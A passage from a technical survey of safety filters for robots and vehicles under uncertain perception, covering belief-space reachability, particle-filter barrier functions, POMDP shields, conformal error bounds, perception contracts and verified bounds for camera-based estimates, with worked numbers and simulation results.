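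### A safe set of distributions

A belief is a probability distribution over the true state, given the observations so far. After a command u and a reading y, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(x′) ∝ P(y | x′) · Σₓ P(x′ | x, u) b(x).

The sum predicts where the system has moved, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that explain the reading well.

The filter always has the exact belief, so it can treat the belief as the state of a new system. The constraint set then consists of the beliefs under which the current probability of a violation is at most ε. As with physical states, some of these beliefs are unsafe because the probability will eventually exceed ε whatever the commands. The safe set contains the beliefs from which some control law can keep the probability at or below ε at all later times.

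A command moves the system and also changes the information the filter will have. Suppose that the vehicle stands still at an estimated distance of 0.5, that each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the filter requires a margin of three standard deviations on top of the stopping distance. After one reading the margin is 0.6, which exceeds the estimated distance, so the filter blocks any approach. After four independent readings the standard deviation is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3. If the estimate is still 0.5, there is 0.2 left for stopping, which allows speeds up to 0.63. Driving slowly also helps, because the vehicle collects more readings per unit of distance. A fixed error bound does not shrink as readings accumulate, so a filter that uses one may block a manoeuvre that further readings would have shown to be safe.

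### Estimation-Aware Reachability

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, compute a safe set of this kind for Kalman filters and their relatives. Their state z combines the quantities that the vehicle knows exactly, the estimate of the others, and the covariance of that estimate. A belief counts as unsafe when

ℓ(z) = l(p̂) − κ√λ_max(Σ_pp) ≤ 0.

Here l(p̂) is the distance from the estimated position to the obstacle, and λ_max(Σ_pp) is the largest variance of the position error in any direction. With κ = 3, the estimated position must stay more than three standard deviations from the obstacle, so the margin grows and shrinks with the covariance.

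Each reading also shifts the estimate, and nobody can know these shifts in advance. Paudel and Borquez treat them as the moves of an opponent, who may choose any innovation e with

|eᵢ| ≤ κ√Sᵢᵢ, S = CΣCᵀ + R,

along with any physical disturbance within its bounds. The controller tries to keep the lowest value of ℓ over the horizon as high as possible, and the opponent tries to push it down. The result of this game is the value V(z). If V is positive, the controller can keep the belief out of the unsafe set. The filter lets the primary controller act until V is close to zero, and then applies the best command from the game.

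Their theorem connects the belief to the true state. If V is positive at some instant, the true position is outside the obstacle at that instant with probability at least

1 − P(χ²ₙ > κ²),

where χ²ₙ is the sum of n squared standard normal variables and n is the number of position coordinates. In two dimensions this is 1 − e^(−κ²/2), or 0.865 for κ = 2 and 0.989 for κ = 3. The guarantee applies to each instant separately. Paudel and Borquez name a guarantee for the whole trajectory as the stronger goal, which they don't establish.

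A positive value certifies only the belief. To say anything about the true state, the theorem needs the premise that the estimator is consistent, meaning that Σ is the true covariance of its errors, and that these errors are Gaussian. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, a margin of κ = 3 amounts to only 1.5 true standard deviations, and the probability falls from 0.989 to 0.675. V stays the same, because it depends on the reported covariance. (A known upper bound on the true covariance is also enough for the theorem.)

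V is guaranteed to stay positive only while the innovations stay within the limits the game assumes, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Over longer periods, the game's opponent is harsher than real noise because it can push in the same harmful direction the whole time.

The computation is approximate too. A grid is impractical for the six to nine variables in these examples, so Paudel and Borquez train a neural network to solve the game over a one-second horizon. They could check its solution against a grid on one slice of the pursuit problem below, where the network labelled 4% to 9% of the unsafe region as safe.

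Three simulations tested the filter. In the first, a vehicle evades a pursuer whose position it can only estimate. In the second, a quadrotor flies past an obstacle in the worst possible wind. The quadrotor uses an H-infinity filter, which is related to the Kalman filter but treats noise as an unknown disturbance and gives an upper bound on the covariance. In the third, a car finds its position from a radio beacon whose noise grows with distance, and it has to pass an obstacle while driving away from the beacon.

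The comparison included a belief control barrier function, which *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) introduced for robots with Kalman filters. It is an active set invariance filter whose h depends on the Kalman filter's mean and covariance, and it can run up to 1,000 times a second. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision for κ = 3. Each entry is based on 7,500 runs in the first column and 2,000 in the others.

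| Filter | Pursuit | Quadrotor | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary reachability filter, applied to the estimate | 26.9% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| The same with a fixed margin for typical covariance | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| The same with a fixed margin for the largest covariance | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Belief control barrier function | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware filter | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

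The larger fixed margin also prevented every collision in the last two tests, but it interfered more. In the beacon test it was active in 49% of time steps, and the estimation-aware filter in 29%. In the pursuit, corrections to the estimate gradually used up the fixed margins. The belief barrier function had a similar weakness, because its constraint assumes that the innovation is zero. In the beacon test, readings pushed the belief past its barrier in 78% of runs.

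In the pursuit test, which has deliberately large noise, the estimation-aware filter intervened in 91% to 100% of runs. When the pursuit started with a very small covariance, 2.5% of runs still ended in a collision. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits the risk at any one instant to 1.1%, because a run contains many instants. The pursuit and beacon simulations used the noise strengths that the estimator assumed, so they don't test how the filter performs with a wrong covariance.

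### Barrier functions on a cloud of particles

A mean and a covariance describe a belief poorly when, for example, a robot could be in either of two rooms. A particle filter instead represents the belief by thousands of possible states, called particles. It moves each particle according to the model, with random noise drawn separately for each. After each reading, it draws a new collection in which particles that fit the reading well appear more often.

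*Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) defines a safe set of such particle clouds. It evaluates h at every particle and averages the values over the worst share α, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk. If this average is non-negative for the true belief, the robot is safe at that moment with probability at least 1 − α. The particles are only a sample, so the filter uses a lower confidence bound on the average. In a test where the exact value was available, the lower bound was never too optimistic, while the plain sample average was too optimistic in every case with 100 particles and in 54% of cases with 5,000.

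In 100 simulated runs past a forbidden area, a filter that used only the mean of the cloud allowed 46 collisions. The new filter allowed 2 with α = 0.2 and none with α = 0.05. With 5,000 particles, it took about a millisecond per command.

The guarantee holds instant by instant and depends on a doubtful assumption. A reading can change the belief abruptly, and Vahs and Tumova assume that it never pushes the belief out of the safe set, short of extreme outliers. But if some readings lower the probability of being in danger, others must raise it, as with any conditional probability. A belief that is exactly at its risk limit will therefore exceed the limit after some quite ordinary readings. (Between readings, the proof also relies on the almost-sure theorem for safe sets with corners, whose published proof has the gap described earlier.)

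*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends the guarantee to a finite mission. For each particle, the filter records the lowest h since the last reading. It then selects the roughly 1 − δ of particles with the highest recorded values and finds the smallest change to the command that keeps them all safe. If such a command always exists, the theorem guarantees that the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − δ until the next reading and at least (1 − δ)^M over M readings. The theorem still assumes that no reading makes a safe belief unsafe.

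The designer calculates δ from the total risk and the number of readings, as for a limit on the risk at every step. (The paper misprints the formula.) The method requires at least (1 − δ)/δ particles, which is about 5,000 for a total risk of 1% over 50 readings and about 50 billion for a total risk of 10⁻⁹ over the same number of readings.

The bound can be much weaker than the observed performance. In one test, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and δ had to be 0.1 for it to move at all. Over the 50 readings of a ten-second run, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. In the simulations, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

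The theorem also has a gap. It uses conformal prediction, which ranks a new sample among earlier ones drawn in the same way, so the true state must be interchangeable with the particles. But the filter chooses its command to keep the particles safe, without access to the true state, so the command will tend to work better for the particles than for the true state. With thousands of particles and a command of only two components, the difference is probably small, but the theorem doesn't bound it.

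A safety filter on beliefs has a practical problem as well. A robot that doesn't know where it is may have no safe way to move towards its goal, so it stays put. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a separate controller for gathering information. It uses a learned function W that is positive while the belief is too spread out, and it picks the command closest to the goal-directed one that satisfies

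E[W(b_{k+1})] ≤ cW(b_k), with c between 0 and 1.

The following results are for a robot that measures its distance to an antenna, with 100 runs per row.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the goal from the mean estimate | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| With the safety filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| With both | 95% | 98% | 95% |

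The robot has to move away from the goal to find out where it is. Without the safety filter, it often enters the forbidden area while doing so, and without information gathering, it gets stuck. The safety filter and information gathering can also block each other. When this happens, a monitor makes the robot gather information in another direction, but this does not guarantee progress.

The system also ran on a floating platform that imitates a spacecraft with failed cameras. The platform used 8,000 particles to estimate its position from impacts with the walls, and its safety filter ran 50 times a second. In one run, it bumped into the top wall, which narrowed its belief about its position enough to pass through a corridor, and then bumped again to confirm that it had arrived.

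### When the hidden state is an intention

The unknown quantity may be what another person wants. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) considers a car approaching someone who may cross the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, or which of nine points they are heading for. The car's belief-space filter uses 18 numbers, seven for the positions and motion and eleven for the probabilities of these hypotheses.

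The filter solves a game against the other person, but it considers only moves that are possible under hypotheses whose probability is still above a threshold. As the car observes the person, it rules out hypotheses and can drive less defensively. The exact solution of this game keeps the car safe if the person's actual move is always among those the filter considers.

In 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause collisions, the filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of cases, and the car completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored the belief, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%. An exact worst-case filter would not fail from a state it had certified, so the 77.7% reflects errors in the learned approximation more than a flaw in worst-case filtering. The opponent also learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform.

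Because neither the inference nor the neural network is reliable, Hu certifies the finished filter by simulation. The method draws N starting states, simulates ten seconds from each, and counts k failures. It then finds a failure rate ε such that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

If the true rate were ε or higher, the probability of k or fewer failures in N runs would be at most β. With N = 20,000, k = 438 and β = 10⁻⁵, the certified safety level is 97.34%. The inference failed in only 475 runs, but 338 of those runs were unsafe. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict which starting states would make the inference fail and excluded them, about 5% of the total. This left 107 failures in a new set of 20,000 runs and raised the certified level to 99.21%.

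The certificate covers ten seconds, starting states drawn the same way as in the test, and one fixed opponent. It also covers only one primary controller, because the simulations include that controller. Retraining the controller means repeating the certification, which gives up the main attraction of run time assurance. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) also distinguish guarantees for one primary controller from guarantees that hold for every primary controller, and they ask for the second kind.

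### Shields for partially observed models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a finite model in which the controller sees only observations that depend on the state, not the state itself. The simplest shields for POMDPs track only which states have a probability above zero, a set called the belief support. This is set-membership estimation for a finite model. As *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) explains, a shield can update this set without knowing any probabilities, as long as it knows which transitions and observations are possible.

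Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, call a belief winning if some control law reaches the goal from it with probability one and enters a forbidden state with probability zero. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support. The shield that Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use to protect a learning program permits an action only if every support that could follow is also winning. The system then never enters a forbidden state, over any length of time. A shield that only avoids forbidden states may end up blocking every action, and including the goal in the requirement prevents such dead ends. (The shield can't force the program to go to the goal.)

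The method needs a lot of computation, since a model with 20 states already has about a million possible supports. It is also very cautious, because a state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as any other. If a camera can confuse any two states, however rarely, its observations never rule out any state.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the probabilities but allow for errors in them. They assume known dynamics and use labelled data to estimate an interval for the probability of each observation in each state. Many beliefs are then consistent with the same history, and the shield keeps a set that contains them all. It starts from an ordinary shield that assumes the state is fully visible. It permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the probability that the ordinary shield would permit that action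 is at least some threshold.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing, and speeding up is safe near the centreline but not near the edge of the runway. Before any camera report, the chance of being near the edge is 10%. The camera reports "centre" with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 at the centre, and between 0.05 and 0.20 near the edge. After one such report, the chance of being at the centre is at least 97.6%, so the interval shield with a threshold of 98% blocks the command to speed up. A shield that used the midpoints of the intervals would calculate 98.5% and permit the command. A support-based shield would block it after any number of reports. If the aircraft waits for a second image with an independent error and the report is again "centre", the chance of being at the centre is at least 99.5%, and the interval shield permits the command.

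The guarantee covers a finite horizon and holds with high probability over the training data. The set of beliefs has no simple exact form, so the shield encloses it in a larger set by solving linear programs at every update. Shields of this type were safer than earlier methods on four test problems, including aircraft taxiing and balancing a pole on a cart. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A version that samples beliefs scales to larger models, but it may miss the worst belief and has no guarantee. A fully observed model is a special case of a POMDP, so the conflict between safety and non-interference that Heck and colleagues proved also applies here.

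### Monitoring with hidden states, probabilities and nondeterminism

All of these filters have to track what the state might be, and how hard this is depends on the kinds of uncertainty involved. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies an aircraft on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. A perception system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates. Nobody has reliable statistics on what the driver will do, so the paper models the driver's choices as nondeterministic. The monitor has to decide whether the risk is high enough to abort the landing.

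The monitor could keep one set of possible states if all the uncertainty were nondeterministic, or one probability distribution if it were all random. Either takes little computation to update. With both kinds of uncertainty, each sequence of choices by the driver leads to its own distribution, and the monitor must keep them all. If the driver can wait or move at every step, there are up to 1,024 distributions after 10 steps and about a million after 20.

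The monitor must keep more than the distribution that is most dangerous now. A vehicle waiting at the edge of the runway may be less dangerous now than one that is almost across, but more dangerous two steps later. The monitor can discard any distribution that is a weighted average of others, and Junges and colleagues found this essential in practice. They also prove that the number of remaining distributions still grows exponentially in the worst case.

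Their alternative doesn't keep a running estimate. For a sequence of observations τ, they define the risk as

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ_π P_σ(π | τ) · r(last state of π),

where σ is a rule for the driver's choices, π is a possible path of the system, and r is the risk attached to a state, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. The method unrolls the model along the observed sequence and turns the question into a standard one about the conditional probability of reaching certain states. Existing algorithms answer this in polynomial time. On some of their benchmarks, the method with running estimates was still competitive.

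The result is a monitor for one given sequence of observations, and it doesn't choose commands. A filter's task is harder because it must also account for the observations that each command might lead to.

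## Where the error bound for learned perception comes from

The filters that work from estimates or beliefs need a description of the sensor, such as an error bound ε, a covariance, or a range for how often a camera misreports. A designer can start from the data sheet for a laser rangefinder, but a neural network that turns camera images into state estimates doesn't have one. The network can be accurate to a few centimetres on thousands of images and wrong by metres on the next, and its designers usually can't tell in advance which image that will be. The bound has to come from data, an analysis of the network, or both.

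### Training data nearby

Dean and colleagues, who introduced the measurement-robust barrier condition in 2020, also made an early attempt to say where its ε could come from. Their idea is that a network should do well at states close to many of its training examples. At a true state x, they assume that the error is at most

Lγ + σ/√N(x),

where N(x) is the number of training images recorded within a distance γ of x. L reflects how smoothly the answer varies from state to state, and σ reflects the noise in the recorded states.

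If L = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the bound with 25 training images nearby is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. With 4 images it is 0.10, and with none there is no bound. A designer can also start from the error the filter tolerates at a state and calculate how many images are needed nearby. If the filter tolerates an error of 0.10, the designer needs more than 4 images, and if it tolerates only 0.06, more than 100. Training images should therefore be densest around the states where the filter tolerates the least error, though these are rarely the states where images are easiest to collect.

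To halve the bound, the designer has to halve γ and fit four times as many images into the smaller neighbourhood as the original one held. This takes 8 times as many images in total with one state variable, and 64 times as many with four.

Dean and colleagues call the formula a simplified model. Its underlying theory gives a high-probability bound for one class of regression methods, whereas most analyses of machine learning concern the average error. Dean and colleagues also assume that the image depends only on the state. If fog comes in and the training images contained none, N(x) and the bound stay the same because the vehicle is still near the same training states. In their Segway simulation, the final evidence for safety was that the observed errors stayed below the tolerable level.

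### Ranking a new error among old ones

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about smoothness or about the shape of the error distribution. The designer takes 99 images that the network was not trained on, with known true states, and records the network's error on each. The bound is the 95th smallest of these errors. The error on a new image is then within the bound with probability at least 95%.

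The proof is a matter of counting. Put the new error together with the 99 old ones. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the bound whenever its rank is 95 or lower, and the chance of this is 95 in 100. (Ties can only raise it.) In general, for n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, with

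k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 errors, the highest coverage available is 99%, from the largest error.

The 95% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and images. About one in 40 calibration sets of size 99 gives a bound whose true coverage is below 90%. If a tenth of all images show rain, the bound could hold for 99% of the dry images and only 59% of the rainy ones. For a vehicle operating in rain, the perception error would then exceed the bound in about four images out of ten.

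### From one image to a whole run

A filter needs its error bound to hold at every update. If the bound holds with 95% probability on each image and the errors are independent, the chance that it holds on all of 100 images is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Errors within a run are usually dependent, and without an assumption about the dependence, a designer has to bound the chance of any miss by the sum of the per-image miss probabilities. To guarantee 95% for the whole run this way, each image may miss with a probability of only 0.0005, which requires a calibration set of at least 1,999 errors.

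Treating a whole run as one data point is simpler. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) scores each calibration run by its largest estimation error. By the same counting argument, the 95th smallest score from 99 runs bounds the error throughout a new run with probability at least 95%. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable.

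Their simulated vehicle steers between round obstacles for five seconds, using position readings with an error of up to 0.1 on each axis. From 500 runs, they obtained an error radius of 0.0742 for a miss rate of 5%. They enlarged the obstacles accordingly and calculated the filter's safe set by treating the remaining errors as an opponent's moves. In the simulations, the vehicle stayed safe more often than the guaranteed 95%. (The paper also allows for the error growing between samples, but its growth rate of 0.0146 is too small. The sensor noise alone can move the position estimate at a rate of 0.2 per axis.)

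The radius of 0.0742 applies to random disturbances like those in the calibration runs. The vehicle's model allows a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each acceleration, and the estimator never corrects its speed estimate. A steady push of 0.1 for five seconds would put the speed estimate off by 0.5, nearly seven times the radius. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so the calibration runs contain no error close to this size. A conformal bound therefore can't replace a worst-case bound, even when the disturbances stay within the same limits at every moment.

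### The filter changes what the camera sees

Exchangeability requires the calibration runs and the real run to come from the same process, which includes the filter. Suppose a designer calibrates a camera while a careful driver brakes gently. In the real run, the filter brakes hard near the wall, which makes the vehicle's nose dip and shifts the wall in the image. The recorded errors don't include this effect, which appears when the bound matters most.

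*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go. The error in the example is in the plant model, but a perception error that depends on the commands can break the guarantee in the same way. The model is ẋ = u, the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and the requirement is x ≥ 0. The calibration runs apply u = −0.3 for two time units. In these runs the state grows and is always safe, and the 90% conformal bound on the model error is 1.34.

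A barrier filter with this margin has to apply a command of at least u = 1.34 − 0.5x. In the model, this command pushes the state away from the boundary, but in the real system it pushes the state towards it. From x = 1, the filter commands 0.84 and the state falls at a rate of 1.68. Every filtered run exceeds the error bound and becomes unsafe with probability one. The calibration data were correct and came from safe runs, but those runs contained only small commands.

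Recalibrating with the filter running gives a new bound, but that bound changes the filter, which then produces new errors. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore repeat the calibration until the radius settles. In their example the radius settles immediately because the command cancels out of the estimation error, which usually does not happen with a camera.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the next change. If a change of size Δ in the margin can raise the error score by at most κΔ, the next margin r′ has to satisfy

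r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the present margin and q is the conformal bound measured under it. For κ = 0.3, r = 1 and q = 1.2, the smallest solution is about 1.29. The extra 0.09 pays for the errors that the larger margin may itself cause. The designer has to know κ, and the formula that the paper derives for it grows exponentially with the length of the run.

They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs in each of 20 rounds. The error bound was supposed to hold in 90% of runs. It held in 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with plain recalibration, and 99.8% with the allowance. All three versions avoided every obstacle in every run, so a broken bound doesn't always lead to a crash, though it does remove the reason for expecting safety.

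Making the filter more cautious can also take the system into states unlike the filter's training data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested learned filters with an adjustable threshold for taking over. Earlier takeovers did not reliably reduce the number of violations. This may be because there were only 50 trials, or because early takeovers led to states missing from the training data, where the learned backup behaves unpredictably.

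Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability. It widens the bound after each miss and narrows it after each success, so the share of misses approaches the target over a long period. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it to decide when a learned filter should take over, and tests it on two vision-based navigation tasks. But a long-run average is a weak guarantee for a vehicle, because the misses could all happen on the same dangerous bend.

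Many recent methods still rely on this premise and say so. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) controls a system from camera images and keeps it in the region where most of the calibration data lie, but its guarantee still assumes that errors in operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Hu warns that the certificate for the car and the pedestrian may fail if the car's behaviour changes how people move. That certificate, like any bound calibrated with the filter running, also holds for only one primary controller.

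### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from the control loop instead of the network. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x the set M(x) of outputs the perception system may produce there. It has to meet two conditions on an invariant set R:

- Correctness: from every x in R, every output in M(x) leads the controller to a command that keeps the system in R.
- Conformance: at every x in R, and in every environment under consideration, the network's actual output lies in M(x).

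Correctness doesn't involve the network, so an engineer can prove it with ordinary methods. For the braking vehicle, let the speed be known exactly and let the controller brake whenever the estimated distance is less than v²/2 + 0.3. It accelerates fully otherwise and updates every 0.1 seconds. At v = 1 it brakes if the estimate is below 0.8. One step of acceleration from this speed is safe if the true distance is at least 0.71. The contract at v = 1 is therefore:

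| True distance | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.71 or more | Any |
| 0.5 to 0.71 | Below 0.8 |

The network may overestimate by just under 0.1 at a distance of 0.7 and by just under 0.3 at 0.5, and underestimates never matter. A single error bound that applied at every distance and in both directions would be much stricter.

Conformance is the weak half because no one has a formula for how rain or a low sun changes an image. Engineers test conformance on data. If 3,000 independent test images contain no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, for images drawn from the same conditions.

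The method was first used to keep a car in a straight lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, with models of 6 and 12 dimensions. Its algorithm refines the contract using both the data and the safety requirement. It identifies the states and environments in which the aircraft can land safely, and can find conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

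During operation the filter receives the output y but needs the state, so it inverts the contract. The set M⁻¹(y) contains every state x for which the contract permits the output y. If conformance holds, the true state is in this set, and a filter that tests every possible state can use the set directly. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns such sets from data with a statistical guarantee and applies them to a real quadcopter that uses a camera to find its landing pad. The main source of error was that the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, which an evaluation on single images would have missed.

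Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the same idea to a simulated car that uses two standard vision networks, YOLO and LaneNet, to follow another car. Another network, trained on recorded data, outputs the range of states that fit the current estimate, and the system passes the riskiest of these states to the unchanged controller. They selected 45 scenarios, in various weather conditions, in which the uncorrected car had violated safety. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures, about a quarter of the scenarios, to a lack of conformance, meaning that the learned range did not contain the true state.

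### Verified bounds under perturbed images

Tests can't account for an attacker who slightly alters an image to mislead the network. For small changes, a verification tool can calculate an error bound from the network's weights. If a layer computes 3y₁ − 2y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are pixel values that are each off by at most 0.021, the result is off by at most 5 × 0.021 = 0.105. Where a layer is nonlinear, the tool encloses its function between two straight lines and passes the resulting bounds to the next layer. The final bounds may be loose, but they hold for every permitted change to the image.

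Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, build a filter on such a calculation. At every update, GUARDIAN

1. takes the possibly altered image and forms the set of all images within ε of it in every pixel,
2. calculates bounds on the network's estimate over this set,
3. widens them by the network's largest error on unaltered images,
4. and passes the desired command on if it is safe from every state in the result, under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise it applies the command with the best worst case.

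The proof requires that one steering direction be safe for all the doubtful states at once, and that the set of possible states be small enough. The filter has to check the second condition during operation.

The main test is a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on with GUARDIAN. At one point the set of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge, but the filter commanded a full right turn, which was safe from every state the aircraft could really be in. Each update took about 0.03 of the 0.1 seconds available. However, the images had only 8 by 16 pixels, while an ordinary camera produces about a million.

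The bound has an advantage over a fixed margin because it varies with the situation. In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. When the landmarks were badly placed, the same attack caused larger errors in some areas. The verified bounds also widened in those areas, and the filter became more conservative only there.

The calculation proves that small changes to the image can't move the estimate far, but not that the estimate was right in the first place. A network that is always wrong by 5 metres can have very tight verified bounds. Step 3 accounts for accuracy with an error bound on unaltered images. Rober and colleagues expect a calibration stage after training to supply this bound, and that stage has all the difficulties of the other methods. Fog can also change the image too much for the proof to apply, since it can alter every pixel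 by far more than 0.021.

### Objects that the network misses

An error bound applies only when the detector produces an estimate. In one bad-weather scene in the car-following simulations of Miao and colleagues, the detector missed a nearby vehicle. When this happens, the filter has no distance to correct, and no finite ε bounds the error.

Calibration can hide this problem if the designer records errors only for objects that the network detected, because a bound with 95% coverage of those objects doesn't account for missed ones. If the network misses 2% of objects, the true coverage is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. To avoid overstating coverage, the designer can count each miss as an infinite error. With 99 calibration cases, the conformal bound is the 95th smallest error, which is finite only if the network missed at most four objects. If it missed five or more, the bound is infinite, and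 the filter has to allow for an object being anywhere.

A contract can handle misses better because it can restrict the output "nothing ahead" like any other output. At v = 1, the braking vehicle's contract would forbid this output when the wall is closer than 0.71 and allow it beyond that. If the network conforms to the contract, the output means there is no wall within 0.71.

In practice this leads to a speed limit: a vehicle must be able to stop within the distance that its sensors can reliably clear. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

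1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

If a pallet is partly hidden and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the robot has to slow to about 1.04 metres per second, even if its map shows an empty aisle.

We still have to quantify "reliably clear." If the network misses an object in 2% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is about three in a billion. But if the object's unusual shape causes the misses, the network will probably miss it in all five images, and the chance of five misses in a row remains close to 2%.

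### Two checks and one camera

Although the Simplex proof allows the primary controller to fail in any way, its failure rate can be multiplied by the filter's only if the two fail independently. In that case, if the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses one such command in 1,000, an accident should occur once in a million hours. But if both use the same camera and its data put the wall too far away, the controller accelerates because the road appears clear, and the filter allows the command for the same reason. The accident rate is then close to the rate of the camera fault. In Or's warehouse, the planner proposes a shortcut based on an outdated map, and the low-level controller accepts it because it uses the same map.

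A second sensor can expose some of these faults. If two distance sensors are each accurate to 0.1, their readings can differ by at most 0.2, so a difference of 0.35 proves that at least one is outside its bound. Readings that agree don't prove that either sensor is within its bound, because both may be wrong in the same direction. If at most one of three such sensors is faulty, the middle reading is always within 0.1 of the true distance. Fog can make three identical cameras fail together, which violates this assumption, so engineers prefer sensors that fail for different reasons, such as a camera and a radar.

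Cofer, Amundson and colleagues at Collins Aerospace demonstrated this approach in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). They used a neural network to steer an aircraft on the ground and added several diverse monitors around it, in an architecture based on the ASTM standard. The system stayed safe despite defects in the network.

Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) expresses the conditions for verified safety as a logical formula, gives each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and then combines these probabilities. If safety requires both an accurate model and an accurate camera, and each is accurate with probability 0.95, the probability that both are accurate is 0.9025 if the two are independent and at least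 0.90 otherwise.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask whether a guarantee obtained in one environment still holds in another. They use data from the original environment to find intervals for the network's error probabilities. A model checker then calculates the lowest probability of safety that these intervals allow. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the original intervals.

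Suppose the old interval for one error rate runs from 2% to 6%, and the system is at least 95% safe for every rate in that interval. In the new environment, the network makes 5 errors on 100 images. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate lies in the interval is about 0.55, so we can be about 55% confident that the system is at least 95% safe there. With 20 errors, the confidence would be practically zero. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route-following task and on a car that uses a camera to climb a hill, and it reliably detected changed environments. The method needs true states from the new environment, so someone has to measure them before the system relies on the result.

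An alarm only helps if there is a safe response that doesn't depend on the faulty sensor. For the braking vehicle, full braking is such a response, as long as the alarm comes before the vehicle leaves its safe set. Hu suggests a milder response for the car and the pedestrian, in which the car responds to poor inference by falling back to a conservative filter that doesn't use the belief.

### Tests under changed conditions

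Designers can also roughly measure how unfamiliar an image is to a network. One way is to train several copies of the network from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. Another method, SCOD, needs less computation. It compares a single network's sensitivity on the new image with its sensitivity on the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) turns such a score into an error margin. It finds the largest ratio of error to score on familiar images with known states, after removing outliers. During operation, it multiplies the current score by this ratio and uses the result as ε in the measurement-robust condition.

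The test used a simulated model car that locates an obstacle with a laser scanner. The network was trained on round obstacles with a radius of at most 0.5 metres. The test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each row is based on 1,000 runs with these obstacles, and the last two columns show how often the margin covered the actual error.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Distance error covered | Angle error covered |
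|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – | – |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0 | 20.6% | 54.4% |
| Margin from several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0 | 70.3% | 99.99% |

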